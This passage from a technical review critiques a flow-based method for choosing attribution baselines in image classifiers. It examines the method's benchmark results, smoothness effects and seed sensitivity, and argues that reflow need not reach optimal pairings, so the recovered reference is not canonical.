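The standard deviations are large because scores vary greatly from image to image. For zero deletion on CIFAR-10, the flow leads Integrated Gradients by 0.214, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the two methods' scores were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 0.14 with 100 images and 0.04 with 1,000. On CelebA-HQ the lead is 0.004, which would be twice its standard error only with nearly 50,000 images. Both methods explain the same images, so comparing them image by image could be much more precise, but that precision can't be calculated from each method's standard deviation alone.

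The DDIM path has the lowest zero deletion score on both datasets, and the flow beats it only on blur deletion for CIFAR-10. The DDIM path comes from a diffusion model, which isn't trained to minimise the distance travelled and whose paths bend more than the flow's. These results support using a generative model, but they are not evidence that moving noise to data with the least action improves deletion scores.

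GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients have almost the same score in every column. This would happen if the background consisted of inputs close to the fixed reference, as in the example on Captum's PyPI page. Zhang and colleagues do not say what background they used, so their benchmark provides little evidence of how the recovered reference compares with a background of real photographs. If the background was noise like the generator's, GradientSHAP would come close to the missing control, but it cannot be used as one without that information.

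The benchmark also fits poorly with the ablation. In the benchmark, the flow's lead over Integrated Gradients is about three times as large with blur (0.620) as with zeros (0.214). In the ablation, its lead was 24 times as large with blur (0.073) as with black pixels (0.003). The ablation therefore accounts for the flow's lead on blur deletion better than for its lead on zero deletion.

### Smoother maps and blur deletion

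On CelebA-HQ, the two methods without a reference did far better on blur deletion than all four methods with one. A possible reason is that their maps are smoother. Zhang and colleagues measure roughness with a score they call structure-aware total variation:

$$\mathrm{SATV}(\phi) = \sum_{u,v} \lVert \nabla \phi_{u,v} \rVert_1 \, \exp\!\big(-10\,\lVert \nabla I_{u,v} \rVert_2\big).$$

Here $\nabla\phi_{u,v}$ is the change in attribution between neighbouring pixels at position $(u, v)$, and $\nabla I_{u,v}$ is the change in the image. The exponential shrinks the penalty at edges in the image, so the score is high when attributions vary sharply in flat areas of the image.

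On CelebA-HQ, roughness is 0.001 for the two methods without a reference, 0.003 for the flow and DDIM, and 0.010 to 0.011 for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. These three groups rank in the same order on blur deletion score. The two rankings also match on CIFAR-10, except that Guided Backpropagation has smoother maps than the flow and DDIM but a worse deletion score.

Some of the flow's advantage on blur deletion may come from smoother maps rather than from identifying the right pixels. A smooth map ranks whole patches together, and blurring a patch wipes out its detail, while a rough map scatters its highest-ranked pixels across the image, where blurring them leaves most shapes recognisable. One could check this by blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients before ranking the pixels.

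Smoothness alone doesn't show that a map is accurate. A map with the same value everywhere has a roughness of zero, and Zhang and colleagues warn that smooth maps can score well even when they misrepresent the model. They also measure how well the edges in a map line up with the edges in the image, but an edge detector would do well on that measure without using the classifier.

### Measuring the path against its own generator

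Another measure, flow consistency error, compares the velocity along a path with the trained flow's velocity at the same points. On CelebA-HQ, the error was 1.78 for the flow, about 280,000 for DDIM and 1.3 million for Integrated Gradients. *Axiomatic On-Manifold Shapley via Optimal Generative Flows*, the March 2026 version of the paper, took this as proof that Integrated Gradients passes through unrealistic images while the flow does not.

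The comparison is circular because the flow's path solves the same equation that the measure tests. Even a badly trained flow would have an error near zero if the solver took small enough steps. The current version of the paper acknowledges the circularity and calls the measure an internal diagnostic that should not be used to rank methods.

Zhang and colleagues also divide the length of each path by the distance between its ends. The ratio is 1.023 for the flow on CIFAR-10 and 1.011 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 1.059 and 1.047 for DDIM. A path with a ratio close to 1 can still bend noticeably. If a path is a shallow, even arc and is 2.3 per cent longer than the straight line between its ends, its middle lies about 9 per cent of that line's length away from the line.

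### Numerical error and agreement between trained flows

Zhang and colleagues ran two other experiments on small photographs of birds, using a classifier that is only about 57 per cent accurate. The first was the completeness check. With the default 50 steps, the attributions' total differed from the score gap by 5.3 per cent, or 0.41 logits on average, which implies an average score gap of about 7.7 logits. The classifier therefore usually gave the recovered noise a very different score from the photograph, so the score gap was large enough to explain.

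This experiment used a model with one round of reflow. The CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ benchmarks used models without reflow, whose paths bend more, so their error could be larger for the same number of steps.

The second experiment tested whether separately trained flows give the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained flows with three random seeds and compared the attributions for 50 photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two attribution maps rank all the pixels in the same order.

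| Measure | Without reflow | With reflow |
|---|---|---|
| Action (mean squared speed) | 3,179 ± 296 | 3,007 ± 340 |
| Variance of pixel attributions | 0.0032 ± 0.0021 | 0.0010 ± 0.0008 |
| Structural similarity of the maps | 0.716 ± 0.080 | 0.911 ± 0.051 |
| Rank correlation | 0.662 ± 0.087 | 0.882 ± 0.061 |

Without reflow, the choice of seed changes the ranking of the pixels considerably. The image benchmarks used one published flow per dataset and no reflow, so another flow trained on the same photographs might recover different references and rank the pixels differently. The agreement measured on birds may be too high, because these flows were fine-tuned from pretrained models, possibly the same one.

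Zhang and colleagues connect the improvement to the lower action. But reflow also makes training easier, because the network has fewer conflicting velocities to average out. That alone should make networks trained from different seeds agree more closely, whether or not the pairs are optimal, so their agreement does not prove that the flows have found the least-action pairing.

The same limit applies to a test of partly trained flows. As training went on, the velocities and attributions both moved closer to those of the finished model, with a median correlation above 0.95 between the velocity error and the attribution error. Both errors were measured against the finished model, so the test shows that the attributions stabilize during training, but not that they approach the optimal ones.

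### A test with a known optimum

For Gaussian noise and Gaussian data, a formula gives the least-action flow exactly. Zhang and colleagues used such a case, with ten correlated features, to measure how close their trained flows come to the exact one. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Measure | Exact optimum | Without reflow | One round of reflow | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess action, as a share of the minimum | 0 | 0.2205 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
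| Relative error of the velocities | 0 | 0.2933 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Curvature | 0.00003 | 0.0763 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

One round of reflow removes almost all of the excess action, and a second round has no measurable effect. For Gaussian data, the first flow already produces the optimal pairs of noise and data, though these results make it look as if reflow finds them. *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* (Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon, 2025) proves this for any two Gaussian distributions that vary along the same axes. Standard Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, so it shares axes with any Gaussian data, and shifting the data's mean makes no difference.

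In this test, an exactly trained first flow would already lead back to the right references. Its paths would still be curved, which accounts for the 22 per cent of excess action, and reflow straightens them. The one-round flow in the running example also led back to the optimal reference along a curved path. The test therefore shows that reflow straightens paths, but straightening them made no consistent difference in the ablation. The test cannot show whether reflow finds the right references for photographs, because photographs are not Gaussian.

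### Straight paths can join the wrong points

There are some mathematical reasons to expect reflow to help. Hertrich and colleagues recall that a round of reflow never increases the mean squared distance between partners, and that the lowest training error reached so far tends to zero as the rounds continue. When the training error is zero, every point moves along a straight line at constant speed. Reflow then has nothing left to change, even though the pairs may not be optimal.

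The bill can show how this happens. Suppose the references come in equal numbers from two discs of radius 0.2, centred on (2, 0) and (4, 0). The data come from two discs of the same size, centred on (2, 1) and (4, 2). Each disc moves to its destination without turning or changing shape.

| Pairing | Mean squared distance | Reference for the order (2, 1) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
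|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (2, 1) and (4, 0) to (4, 2) | 2.5 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 0) to (2, 1) and (2, 0) to (4, 2) | 6.5 | (4, 0) | −1 | 3 |

In the second pairing, the discs swap sides but never overlap, so a network can learn both velocities without conflict. The training error is zero, the paths are straight, and further rounds of reflow do not change the pairing, although its transport cost is more than twice that of the first. Every seed would also produce this pairing. Someone explaining the order (2, 1) would get the reference (4, 0) and a negative attribution for the number of items.

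An earlier proposal restricted the network to velocity fields that are gradients of some function, as the least-action field always is. Its author claimed that reflow could then stop only at the optimal pairing. The second pairing above is a counterexample, since each disc has a constant velocity and a constant field is a gradient. Hertrich and colleagues build a similar counterexample by dividing the space into separate regions and making the transport optimal within each region but not overall. They note that real datasets often consist of separate clusters, so the missing assumption is a serious restriction.

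An input may not have a unique reference. Suppose the noise and the data have the same Gaussian distribution and each noise point $z$ is paired with $-z$. The straight lines between the pairs all pass through the origin at their midpoints. Running the flow backward from any input leads to the origin, and from there the equation allows a path to any noise point, even though the training error is zero. According to Hertrich and colleagues, this cannot happen to the first flow trained on random pairs with smooth noise such as a Gaussian, so the models in the image benchmarks do not have this problem if they are trained well.

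All these examples start from a bad pairing that reflow cannot improve. In practice, reflow starts from random pairs, and the examples do not show that it then ends up at such a pairing. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* (Chambolle and Hertrich, 2026) shows that a sequence of pairings with straight paths can approach a pairing whose paths are not straight. Whether this can happen during reflow is still an open question.

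The results are firmer for a modified procedure that, before each round, takes batches of $N$ pairs and rearranges the partners within each batch to minimise the total squared distance. Any pairing that this procedure converges to has straight paths and a unique reference for almost every input, and no rearrangement of $N$ pairs can reduce its total squared distance. Such a pairing may still not be optimal. When the noise and the data have the same two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the optimal pairing leaves every point where it is, but rearranging $N$ pairs also can't improve the pairing that rotates every point by $180/N$ degrees (45 degrees for $N = 4$). Chambolle and Hertrich prove that the limit is the optimal pairing only if the velocities are also gradients and the distributions meet additional conditions.

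### Whether the recovered reference is canonical

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues called their attributions canonical and claimed that the theory "effectively removes the practitioner's burden of choosing a baseline". But someone still has to choose the noise distribution and the measure of distance. The claim is also about the ideal flow, and the image experiments used an approximation of it.

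For photographs, the recovered reference depends on which flow is used. The benchmarks used flows without reflow, which generally don't produce optimal pairs when the data are not Gaussian. Reflow would bring the pairs closer together on average, but the available theorems don't guarantee that it reaches the optimum. "The reference recovered by a named generator" is therefore a more accurate description of the result than "the canonical reference for the image".

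The current version of the paper is more cautious. It limits its uniqueness result to the ideal problem and notes that different trained flows can approximate different paths with nearly the least action. It claims that its deletion scores are competitive, but not that the method is generally superior. These narrower claims don't affect the measured improvement over a fixed reference, which depends on the experiments and not on whether the recovered reference is optimal.

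### Cost and remaining limits

With the same number of steps, the method takes more computation than Integrated Gradients because it also solves the flow's equation in both directions. Zhang and colleagues give no running times. They say the extra computation matters most for large images and large classifiers, and suggest using fewer steps where a rough total is acceptable, or taking the gradient at the middle of each step. Anyone without a suitable generator also has to train one.

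The paper does not claim that the path stays close to real images. Proving this would require a definition of realistic images and a way to test every point on the path. The flow guarantees at most that the intermediate images follow the distributions it was trained to pass through, which are mixtures of photographs and noise. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may respond unpredictably to such mixtures, so the gradients between the reference and the input may still be unreliable. The generator can also introduce its own biases.

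Repeating the experiments exactly would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues say in the paper's checklist that the submission includes code but not the trained checkpoints or all the low-level settings. Flows trained with different seeds ranked the pixels differently, so a new flow could change the attributions even if everything else stayed the same.
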